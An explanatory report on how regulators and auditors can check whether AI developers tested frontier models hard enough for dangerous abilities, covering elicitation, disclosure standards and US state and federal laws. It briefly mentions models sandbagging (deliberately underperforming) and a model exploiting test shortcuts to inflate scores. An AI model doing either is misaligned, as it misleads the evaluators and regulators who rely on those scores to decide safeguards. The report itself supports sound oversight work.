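# How outsiders can check whether an AI developer tested its models hard enough

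## Why a weak capability test is hard to spot from outside

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems on their own. The results help the company decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections. But a model's score depends a lot on how testers run the test. A model may fail a task when it gets only the question and a single try, but solve it with software tools, more time and fifty tries. Specialists use "elicitation" to mean drawing out a model's best performance, and "under-elicitation" to mean testing so weakly that the score falls well below what the model could do.

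A weak test makes a dangerous model look safe, and a developer who trusts the low score may release the model with too little protection. Regulators, auditors and independent testers therefore have reason to ask whether the developer tested hard enough. But they usually see only a score and some description of the test, which may not be enough to distinguish a capable model that was tested poorly from a weak model that was tested thoroughly.

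### From test to threshold

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes three common kinds of assessment. The cheapest takes days and compares the new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. If doubt remains, developers test the model for particular skills that domain experts believe attackers need but lack, such as troubleshooting laboratory work, which takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. In the most realistic assessments, which simulate a large part of an attack, novices work through a safe stand-in for the laboratory steps, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare their success. These trials are so expensive that the Forum doubts developers can run them for every model.

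*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reduces capability testing to four steps. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, try to get the model to do the proxy tasks, and trigger some protective action if the model succeeds.

Developers are expected to strengthen safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define such thresholds in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, for example by automating whole cyberattacks against reasonably hardened targets, and OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical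 level creates a new kind of threat. Safeguards must then be in place even during development, and OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. An internal group of company leaders weighs test scores with other evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

OpenAI's model Astra shows how crossing a capability threshold can delay a model and limit access to it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in the unreleased model, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the pause could delay any release. By September, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened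 browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks during expert-led tests, which OpenAI described in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. By then it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, and it planned to open the most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers at first.

### What testers can vary

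Suppose testers want to know whether a model can find a flaw in a piece of software and write code that exploits it. They first write a prompt, the text that gives the model its task. The prompt can be one line, or it can include worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. They also choose a scaffold, the software around the model. Without one, the model gives a single written answer, but a good scaffold lets it run its code, read the error message, keep notes and try again.

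Testers also limit the tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), attempts, time and money for a test, which together make up the inference budget. A larger budget often raises the score. Testers may fine-tune the model too, which means training it further on relevant examples. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template from an independent evaluation group, illustrates the work involved. A developer following it tries several scaffolds, trains its models to use tools, and reads the transcripts for simple failures.

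Refusals need separate treatment. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, so the public version may fail a hacking test only because it refused. An attacker may get round the refusals with a trick prompt or some cheap retraining. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends testing special low-refusal versions of a model, and OpenAI has committed to testing a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Developers can also adjust the score. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for the model, in which the company says it counts refusals as successes to get "a conservative upper bound on performance". The reviewer suspects that this adjustment produced most of the few large jumps in Astra's biology scores, so it can also overstate ability. The adjustment corrects only for refusals, so an attempt that failed because the model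 lacked a suitable tool still counts as a failure.

Many obstacles are more mundane. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) mentions CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots) and infrastructure failures, which have nothing to do with the ability under test. A person can clear such obstacles by hand in a few tasks but would struggle to do so in hundreds. Someone also has to notice them first, and outsiders can't tell from a summary score whether anyone looked.

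The Forum says testing effort should match what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. OpenAI aims to match the high end of what it expects from attackers, and the framework adds fine-tuning when the company will release the model's weights (its numerical parameters), because anyone who has them can train the model further. The right amount of testing therefore depends on whom the developer fears and what access that person will have. A bare statement that a model "cannot" do something omits this information, and *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capability, treats such a statement as a claim about a testing configuration rather than about the model.

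### One success outweighs many failures

Barnett and Thiergart point out that the four-step procedure assumes that if evaluators could not make the model do the proxy tasks, it probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to deploy. But failing a task is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than succeeding is that it has one. Testers who see a model write a working exploit know that it can, even if it fails later, whereas a failure shows only that the model did not write one with the prompt, scaffold and budget they used.

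A test with too few attempts can miss a real ability. If a model solves a task in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is about 18% for 10 attempts and about 87% for 100. A team that stops after 10 attempts will therefore see only failures about four times in five. It would need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

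If a model fails a task ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After a hundred failures in a row, that limit falls to about 3%.

Whether a 2% success rate matters depends on the task. An attacker can usually tell at once whether an exploit works, so he can run the model a few hundred times and keep an attempt that succeeded. In laboratory work, each trial may take weeks, so a 2% success rate may be of little use. The choice of statistic also matters. *Open-World Evaluations* distinguishes average performance from the best an agent can do with enough resources to work around incidental failures. A developer could accurately report the same hundred transcripts either as an average score of 2% or as a finding that the model can do the task.

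It is generous to assume that attempts are independent, because those that share a prompt and a scaffold may all fail for the same reason. If the model needs a debugger and the scaffold has none, the success rate under that set-up may be zero, and a thousand attempts will not show what the model could do with a debugger. Repeating attempts puts a limit on the success rate under one set-up, but no similar calculation covers methods that nobody has tried.

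Successful results can also mislead, though the problems are easier to deal with. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the model may have seen test material in training, so it built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. A proxy task can also be easier than the real task it stands in for. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, warns that a model can pass some evaluations without having reached the threshold. A genuine success proves that the model has the ability the task required, but not how far that ability carries over to real harm.

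Developers accept that a test can understate what a model can do. OpenAI, for example, regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, adds that tests of behaviour give no upper bound at all unless the model cooperates, and a model might instead sandbag, or deliberately underperform. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that a lower bound misses the purpose of the exercise. This is a good objection, because a developer needs grounds for saying what a model cannot do before releasing it without extra safeguards.

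OpenAI responds with safety margins, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving room for better techniques, or giving results an expiry date. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on the testing they are meant to correct. A developer has cause for doubt if hard testing shows a model close to the threshold, but weak testing may produce scores so low that the developer never considers whether the model could cross it.

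### Why outsiders doubt a low score

The developer chooses the tasks, the scaffold and the budget, and decides when to stop testing. It also knows the model best. The Forum advises assessment teams to work closely with the staff who carried out the later stages of training, because those staff know which approaches bring out the model's abilities. An outsider who suspects that a better prompt or tool would have changed the result has to challenge people who have worked with the model for months.

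Developers also benefit financially from a result below the threshold. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its safety requirements slow its releases. This incentive can bias a test without anyone falsifying anything, if staff look for a fault in the set-up when a score is alarmingly high but accept a reassuring score without a second look. The Forum reports that, as precautions, most developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build the models, and some write down their methods before they start. It adds that fixing the method in advance is sometimes undesirable, since testers often discover the flaws in an experiment only while running it. That is true, so an outsider cannot treat every change of method as suspicious.

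Astra is evidence against the most cynical reading, since OpenAI reported a result that slowed it down and restricted its product. But the evidence in that case was dramatic. Cases where a developer reports nothing alarming are harder to judge, because the public record contains little evidence about them.

Outsiders sometimes cannot check even the figure a developer reports. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report relaying TechCrunch, describes an OpenAI proposal to limit AI capability based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's published figures come from internal code, and third parties cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so even an accurate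 figure could understate what a model can do.

Weak testing often has innocent causes. One is haste. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, names tight timelines before release as a key challenge in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its quick automated tests take a few days and give low confidence that they have found the most advanced abilities, while its deepest assessments take several weeks. Another cause is the expense of expert testers, computing power and human trials. Testers may also not know the best method. The Forum observes that techniques often improve rapidly after a model's release, so an ability out of reach at launch may become accessible months later.

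About a year after it began, the Institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to the most that a well-motivated attacker could achieve. It had one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world and no product to sell. If such a team under-elicits, some under-elicitation is probably normal, so a gap between a developer's score and a later, higher one is poor evidence of bad faith.

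### Three things an outsider might verify

The question of whether a developer tested its model hard enough combines three questions that need different evidence. The names below are working labels, not established terms in the field.

A faithful report means the developer ran the tests as described and left out no relevant result. If the developer reports a hundred failed attempts, an outsider would want to know that it made all hundred and didn't omit another run in which the model succeeded. Adequate effort means the elicitation met a stated standard, such as matching the money, skill and access of a plausible attacker. The capability ceiling is the most the model could do under any method, known or unknown.

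A developer can truthfully report that it made ten attempts with a bare prompt, but readers will learn almost nothing from that report about what the model can do. A developer can also match the resources of a small criminal group and learn little about what a state could get the same model to do. Barnett and Thiergart explain why making an adequate effort is different from finding the limit of a model's abilities. When the worry is misuse by people, they think a claim of adequate elicitation may be justifiable, because evaluators can have better access than attackers. Evaluators can work with versions that lack safety training and fine-tune them, while the public gets only monitored access. When the worry is that a model will cause harm on its own, there is no human attacker to match, so evaluators must come close to the true limit of the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart find it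 unclear how anyone could justify a claim to have done so.

Proposals for outside checking differ in whether they can assess the faithfulness of the report, the adequacy of the effort or the capability ceiling. Some would require developers to disclose how they tested. Others would let outsiders repeat the tests and try to beat the scores, have auditors examine the process as accountants examine a company's estimates, or preserve the records under seal for later inspection. Sceptics hold that nobody can verify adequacy at all. Each position has to be judged by which of the three it addresses, because success or failure with one settles little about the others.

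## The case for making developers disclose how they tested

The most modest proposal is to make developers publish how they ran a test along with the score. A biosecurity expert who knows that a model had one attempt and no access to scientific databases can explain why its score is probably too low, instead of having to guess from the score alone.

OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model shows why it is useful for developers to disclose a test's format. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that OpenAI had used an easy format, in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later recommended making the model find every correct answer. When it tested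 both models that way, on a slightly different set of questions, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Because OpenAI had named the format in its report, a specialist could at least suspect that the test was too easy to show a difference between the two models.

A disclosure rule also gives developers a reason to test harder. A company that has to print "one attempt per task" beside a reassuring score knows that critics will read it, and running more attempts is usually inexpensive. Even careful companies miss basic steps. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a paper on how to report test results, notes that Anthropic looked back on its own safety policy and found that some of its tests had lacked step-by-step reasoning prompts or best-of-N sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best). If developers listed their techniques for each test, outsiders could spot such gaps too.

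### What a useful disclosure contains

The most detailed proposal is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological ability. It sets out 28 criteria, developed after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives a shorter list of questions that also suits tests of models working through long tasks with tools. OpenAI wrote it for outside evaluators, but a developer could answer the same questions about its own tests. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes also reporting the circumstances of the test, such as who the testers were, what access they had, and how the developer chose and paid them.

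OpenAI wants evaluators to say first what claim the test should support. To show what a model can do at its best, they should use the strongest credible set-up, report its tools, tokens, cost and time, and explain why the set-up is a fair stand-in for the claimed ability. To compare models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. To test safeguards, they should match the test to the attacker they have in mind and describe the attack and the effort behind it. A reader who knows the intended claim can object when a developer uses a score from a standardised comparison as evidence of what a model cannot do.

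The disclosure should identify the model version tested. Developers often test snapshots from before the end of training, which may be weaker than the version they release. McCaslin and colleagues ask a developer that tested only an earlier version to estimate the difference between it and the released one. They also ask which safeguards were active, because a filter that blocks answers about pathogens lowers a biology score regardless of the model's ability. SecureBio gave this information in its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It tested two pre-release versions with the biological content filter off, and had access for about a week, from 2 to 9 April 2026.

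Refusal counts show how much of a low score comes from the model declining to answer. A copy retrained to refuse less can also score too low, because the retraining can damage its abilities. McCaslin and colleagues note that in OpenAI's report on o1, the version with safeguards outscored the one without on two chemical and biological tests. If a developer publishes scores for both versions, readers can check for this problem.

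A specialist can see from a list of tools what the model lacked. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in long cyber exercises when the scaffold used compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of earlier work as a task grows longer. Anyone who reads that a scaffold had no compaction can suspect that a low score on long tasks understates the model's ability. Sample prompts and basic settings also help, though researchers often leave them out. *Frontier Lag* found that only 21.2% of academic papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on.

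Readers also need to know the number of attempts, the scoring rule, and whether the figure is an average or a best result. Scoring can make a model look more or less capable than it is. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but according to OpenAI the figure fell to about 6 hours when METR discounted successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut in the test.

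A single score may not show how much a small token budget limited the model. When the AI Security Institute raised the budget in a cyber exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI cites this result and wants evaluators to disclose when a score is still rising with the budget. A graph of score against budget shows this. A curve that levels off is more reassuring, but only for the scaffold used. The main experiment in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used one scaffold for six models and five benchmarks. This helps isolate the effect of budget but cannot show what a better scaffold would add.

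The cost per success shows whether an attacker could afford to keep trying. At a 2% success rate and $20 an attempt, each success costs about $1,000 on average. OpenAI recommends reporting this figure where testers can measure success over repeated attempts.

Developers need to describe how they fine-tuned a model, because "we fine-tuned the model" could mean an hour of training on a few hundred examples or weeks of training on expert solutions. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to describe the fine-tuning data. A reader would also want to know how much computing power the developer used, because a short training run may fail where a longer one would succeed.

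The most informative disclosure may be the list of methods that testers tried and dropped. If fourteen prompts gave nearly the same score, a fifteenth probably won't change it much, but testers who stopped after the third prompt doubled the score stopped too early. McCaslin and colleagues require developers to report results under major alternative conditions or state that they tried none. Their sample answers for a fictional developer also include staff time: six researchers working for eight weeks, plus 120 hours from outside specialists. OpenAI's closing list covers tokens, running time and cost but leaves out staff hours. Hours are a crude measure of quality, but disclosing them would make it hard for a developer to claim that two days' work by one engineer matched what a well-funded attacker could do.

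### Two disclosures of the same score

Suppose a developer tests an invented model, Heron, on 50 tasks that each require a working exploit for a known software flaw. A short disclosure might read:

> We tested Heron on 50 exploit-writing tasks using strong elicitation.
> It solved 12%, well below our level of concern.

A full disclosure of the same result might read:

> We tested a copy of the release version of Heron, retrained to stop refusing, with content filters off. It refused 3 of 1,000 attempts. It had a terminal, a debugger and a notes file, but no web access. It made 20 attempts at each task, with up to 5 million tokens per attempt, and we counted a task as solved if any exploit worked when we ran it. On average, Heron solved 3% of tasks with one attempt, 10% with five and 12% with ten. Further attempts added nothing, and neither did doubling the token limit. Each attempt cost about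 $15, or $500 per working exploit. We tried four scaffolds and eleven prompts. Scores ranged from 6% to 12%, and we report the best. Fine-tuning on 3,000 worked exploits, with 400 hours of processor time, did not raise the score. We read 100 failed attempts and found no broken tasks. Two engineers spent six weeks on this work.

In the short version, "strong elicitation" could mean six weeks of work or one prompt. The full version helps readers check whether Heron failed because it refused, lacked a debugger, ran out of tokens or had too few tries. Critics can also see that Heron couldn't search the web, as real attackers can, and ask the developer to repeat the test with web access. And readers learn that each working exploit cost $500, so a small criminal group could afford the attacks that Heron does manage. They couldn't learn that from the 12% figure alone.

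An honest developer that had made little effort would have to report that one engineer spent two days on the tests, using one prompt, one attempt per task and no debugger. Readers could then reject the reassuring conclusion without running the model. Even after the full disclosure, they would not know whether the 50 tasks resemble real attacks, whether some untried method would work better, or whether the developer did what it described.

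### What developers have disclosed so far

Reed and colleagues scored the reports on three models from spring 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro) against STREAM. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one report, eight of them in full. No report met the other seven, which included a full account of elicitation. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

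That is a small sample, the scoring involved judgement, and the three scorers had all helped to write the standard, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They also chose companies already among the most open, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit concerned with AI risk, rated the detail of Anthropic's chemical and biological reporting as high and found no such tests reported for DeepSeek's R1. In a later edition, the institute noted that Anthropic had run its final round of tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

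Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on nine aspects, from 0 for no information to 2 for a thorough account. The average was 0.86 overall, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the developer chose and paid the testers. Only seven reports specified resources such as computing power, time or level of access to the model. The sample included reports by METR and the AI Security Institute, so the omissions are not limited to companies that sell products.

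A much larger survey supports this, though it covers benchmarks of every kind. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. Only one party had published a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers usually have no second report to compare.

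It is unclear whether reporting is improving. Reed and colleagues had the impression that safety reports were becoming more detailed, while *Frontier Lag* cites a fall from 58 to 40 in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI companies on their general openness. The two audits of safety reports stop at mid-2025, and newer reports may be better. But in both audits, the least detailed parts included those an outsider needs to judge how hard a developer tested, which supports making disclosure compulsory.

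### Secrets, hazards and boilerplate

A developer could run five set-ups and describe only the one with the lowest score. Requiring it to list everything it tried makes this harder, and so does asking, as STREAM does, whether it decided before the test how to interpret the scores. But a developer willing to hide a run can also leave it off the list, so outsiders need records that they can show to be complete.

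Some details could help an attacker, such as a working method for getting round refusals or a biology question that contains hazardous information. McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold such material from the public if they give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms the relevant facts in the published report. They also accept sample questions with the pathogen's name blacked out. An attacker learns little from the number of attempts, the token limit or the staff hours, so this risk is not a good reason to withhold them.

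Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to disclosure, because a good scaffold may be worth money to a competitor. But a developer could keep its scaffold's code private, run the same model with that scaffold and a well-known public one, and publish both scores. If the private scaffold did no better, readers would have reason to doubt that the developer had tried hard. OpenAI already asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once with Codex, its own coding agent, as a common minimum.

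OpenAI's playbook makes its list of details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" but does not specify who should see what an evaluator holds back. If nobody sees it, evaluators could use the exception to withhold almost anything.

Companies may also learn to write disclosures that reveal little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found this problem in the safety frameworks that Californian and European rules now draw on. Most of the 12 companies they studied used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has done what it promised. McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking concrete questions, such as whether someone independent had reviewed the answer key, instead of only asking how the developer built the test.

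A developer can also report impressive numbers without having tested thoroughly. The fictional developer in STREAM's model answers tried 47 techniques for getting round refusals, but a real one could reach 47 by rewording the same trick. STREAM grades the reporting, not the test, so a developer could earn full marks for a clear account of poor work. Specialists still have to read and judge the disclosure. It also helps if developers can admit a gap without penalty. *Benchmark Contamination* proposes that evaluators who did not control for a problem should record that, so that readers know how to interpret the score.

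Disclosure also adds work for testers, who are often short of time before a release. Staufer and colleagues concede that thorough reporting takes effort away from testing, especially in small organisations. McCaslin and colleagues reply that a few sentences will satisfy many of their criteria. That is plausible for settings the team has already recorded, but describing the methods it abandoned takes more work unless it kept notes along the way.

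### Public summary, confidential detail

The usual answer to worries about secrecy is to disclose in tiers. The public would get the model version, active safeguards, types of tools, number of attempts, budget, refusal rate, staff time and the curve of score against budget. A regulator or another independent body would also get the prompts, scaffold code, fine-tuning data, hazardous questions and methods for getting round safeguards. Reed and colleagues suggest that this body then check whether the elicitation followed best practice and publish its finding.

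*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside AI companies, distinguishes four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. A statement only that a review took place protects secrets well, but the public can't learn from it whether the reviewers thought the testing was good. A useful public statement would identify the withheld material, describe what the reviewers examined, and record any disagreement.

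The confidential tier also needs readers with technical expertise. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that evaluation reports are written mainly for technical audiences, and that policymakers often read them only at a high level because they have limited time and technical knowledge. A regulator without specialist staff could receive every prompt and transcript and still miss an obvious weakness.

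Even a competent reader may be unable to tell whether a developer's account of its testing is true. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge this and note that other fields handle false statements with formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on the politics of AI measurement, calls transparency a weak tool but a precondition for stronger ones, because outsiders can contest a choice only once they know about it.

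Disclosures are most credible when they make the developer look bad. A developer has little reason to claim falsely that it made only one attempt with a bare prompt, so readers can usually believe such an admission and give the score less weight. A claim of six weeks' work and eleven prompts makes the developer look good, and the disclosure alone can't prove it.

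## What the law makes developers disclose, keep and have audited

An official with legal powers could check claims about testing that the public has to take on trust. The official's findings would depend on whether the law requires a developer to publish a summary of its tests, give details to an authority, keep the evidence, or submit to an audit. An accurate summary can still omit the number of attempts, and records are of little use to an official who has no right to ask for them.

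Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model, gave one engineer two days to test it for hacking ability, with one prompt and no debugger, and reported a score well below its threshold. American law would give an official few ways to find this out. The laws in California and New York and the main bill in Congress use the word "elicit" only in their definitions of reportable incidents, to exclude deceptive behaviour that a test was meant to provoke. Of the texts compared here, only the European Union's code of practice directs developers to report how they elicited a model's abilities.

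### California requires a summary

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, such a company must publish a safety framework that describes how it sets and assesses capability thresholds. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part.

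Heron's developer could probably meet this duty with one paragraph stating that it assessed the risk of cyberattacks, that Heron fell below the threshold and that no outsider was involved. The law doesn't require it to disclose the prompt, the tools or the number of attempts. Developers are encouraged but not required to match their industry's best practice, so reporting standards such as STREAM remain voluntary.

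The state's Office of Emergency Services receives a confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. The summary covers only catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models. The law does not require the developer to send the Office the tests it relied on for a public release.

SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish, but they must keep the redacted information for five years. The rule doesn't cover test logs that were never part of a published document, so a developer that publishes only a vague paragraph may have nothing to keep. The law also doesn't give California's Office of Emergency Services the power to demand the redacted passages.

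The more useful provision requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. The state's Attorney General can sue a developer that doesn't, for up to $1 million per violation. If Heron's developer had promised in its framework to fine-tune every model and try several scaffolds, the two-day test would have broken the law. Elicitation can become a legal duty this way, although the statute itself doesn't require it. But this gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep such promises out of the framework, and Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks already hedged important actions with phrases like "as appropriate".

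SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that called two days of work "extensive testing" might violate this rule, but a violation would be harder to prove if the developer reported only the low score.

In either case, the Attorney General first has to learn what happened, most likely from an employee. The law protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General with reasonable cause. It also protects reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public. The engineer who ran the two-day test may well be covered. But if the framework promised nothing about elicitation and the published summary was accurate, she may have no violation to report, even though the test was weak.

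### New York dropped the duty to keep replicable records

New York came closer to making developers keep evidence of how hard they tested, but later abandoned that approach. The first version of its RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, required developers to record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure" and to keep the records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) also required a detailed description of how the developer tested whether someone could make the model more dangerous by modifying it, running it with more computing power or combining it with other software. Those are some of the main methods of elicitation, though the act did not use the word. Penalties went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30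 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, and that its sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client note from the law firm Wiley.

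The amendment repealed the earlier article, and its replacement omits the duty to keep replicable records. The new text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will require large developers to publish much the same summaries as in California from January 1, 2027. The five-year retention rule again covers only redacted information. The maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

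The dropped duty to keep test records was weaker than it looks, because the act expressly gave officials access only to the safety protocol, a document describing the developer's procedures. Replicating the two-day test of Heron would also probably have produced the same low score. But the records would have shown that the test used one prompt and no debugger, which is enough for a specialist to reject the result. They would also still exist if an investigation began three years after release, whereas under the replacement the developer may have deleted them by then.

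The amended act keeps some advantages over California's. Developers must describe their methods "in detail", and a developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. More importantly, the office can make rules, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements where these would help safety and transparency. It could use this power to ask for inference budgets, numbers of attempts and staff hours without new legislation. Its willingness to do so will depend a lot on whether it hires people who know that these details matter.

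### Illinois adds an auditor

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus on frontier AI regulation built around implementing and publishing safety frameworks. Illinois's SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, follows this pattern but also requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Otherwise, the law closely tracks those of California and New York (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

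Carahsoft, a technology reseller, says the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, while Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a local news report, gives 2028. The act probably takes effect in 2027 and the audits begin in 2028. Carahsoft gives maximum penalties of $1 million and then $3 million, the same as in New York, which only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce.

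Cooley (2026), another law firm, reads the act as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that the processes work as intended. That helps outsiders check whether a report is faithful, since an auditor may find that a promised test never took place. It helps less with checking whether the effort was adequate, because a compliance audit measures the developer against its own rules. If Heron's developer promised "appropriate testing", an auditor could stop after confirming that the engineer tested the model. If it promised four scaffolds and a debugger, the same auditor would quickly find the failure.

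The Illinois act also has rules on what the auditor may see and how long the developer keeps the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state must designate any federal rules that are at least as strict, including rules on independent audits, and complying with those rules would then satisfy the corresponding Illinois duties.

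California took a different step in September 2026 and regulated the evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes both laws but mentions no new requirement for developers to hire an evaluator or open their test records.

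Newsom also assembled an expert group, which is to report in November on whether to require evaluators inside the most advanced AI companies and whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit. The audit standards matter more here, because if they covered elicitation, an auditor could fault the two-day test even though the developer's framework allowed it. There is good reason for the standards to be specific about the minimum. In guidelines for policymakers that the station describes, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues conclude that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to meet a legal requirement.

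### The federal bill would open the records

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would give American officials much better access to evidence. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote in September, but the bill had not become law by early October.

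The *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create three tiers of duties. Every company that trains a model above the bill's computing threshold would publish its risk assessments and their results. Large developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish a framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain a licensed verifier for ongoing assessment. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, puts the top tier at roughly five companies.

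The compliance auditor would have a right to all records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit. But the developer could require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and could restrict copying and note-taking, which would slow the review of thousands of test transcripts. The rules for the licensed verifier are better, because the developer would have to tailor its security restrictions narrowly and the verifier would have to report any material limit on its access at least every six months.

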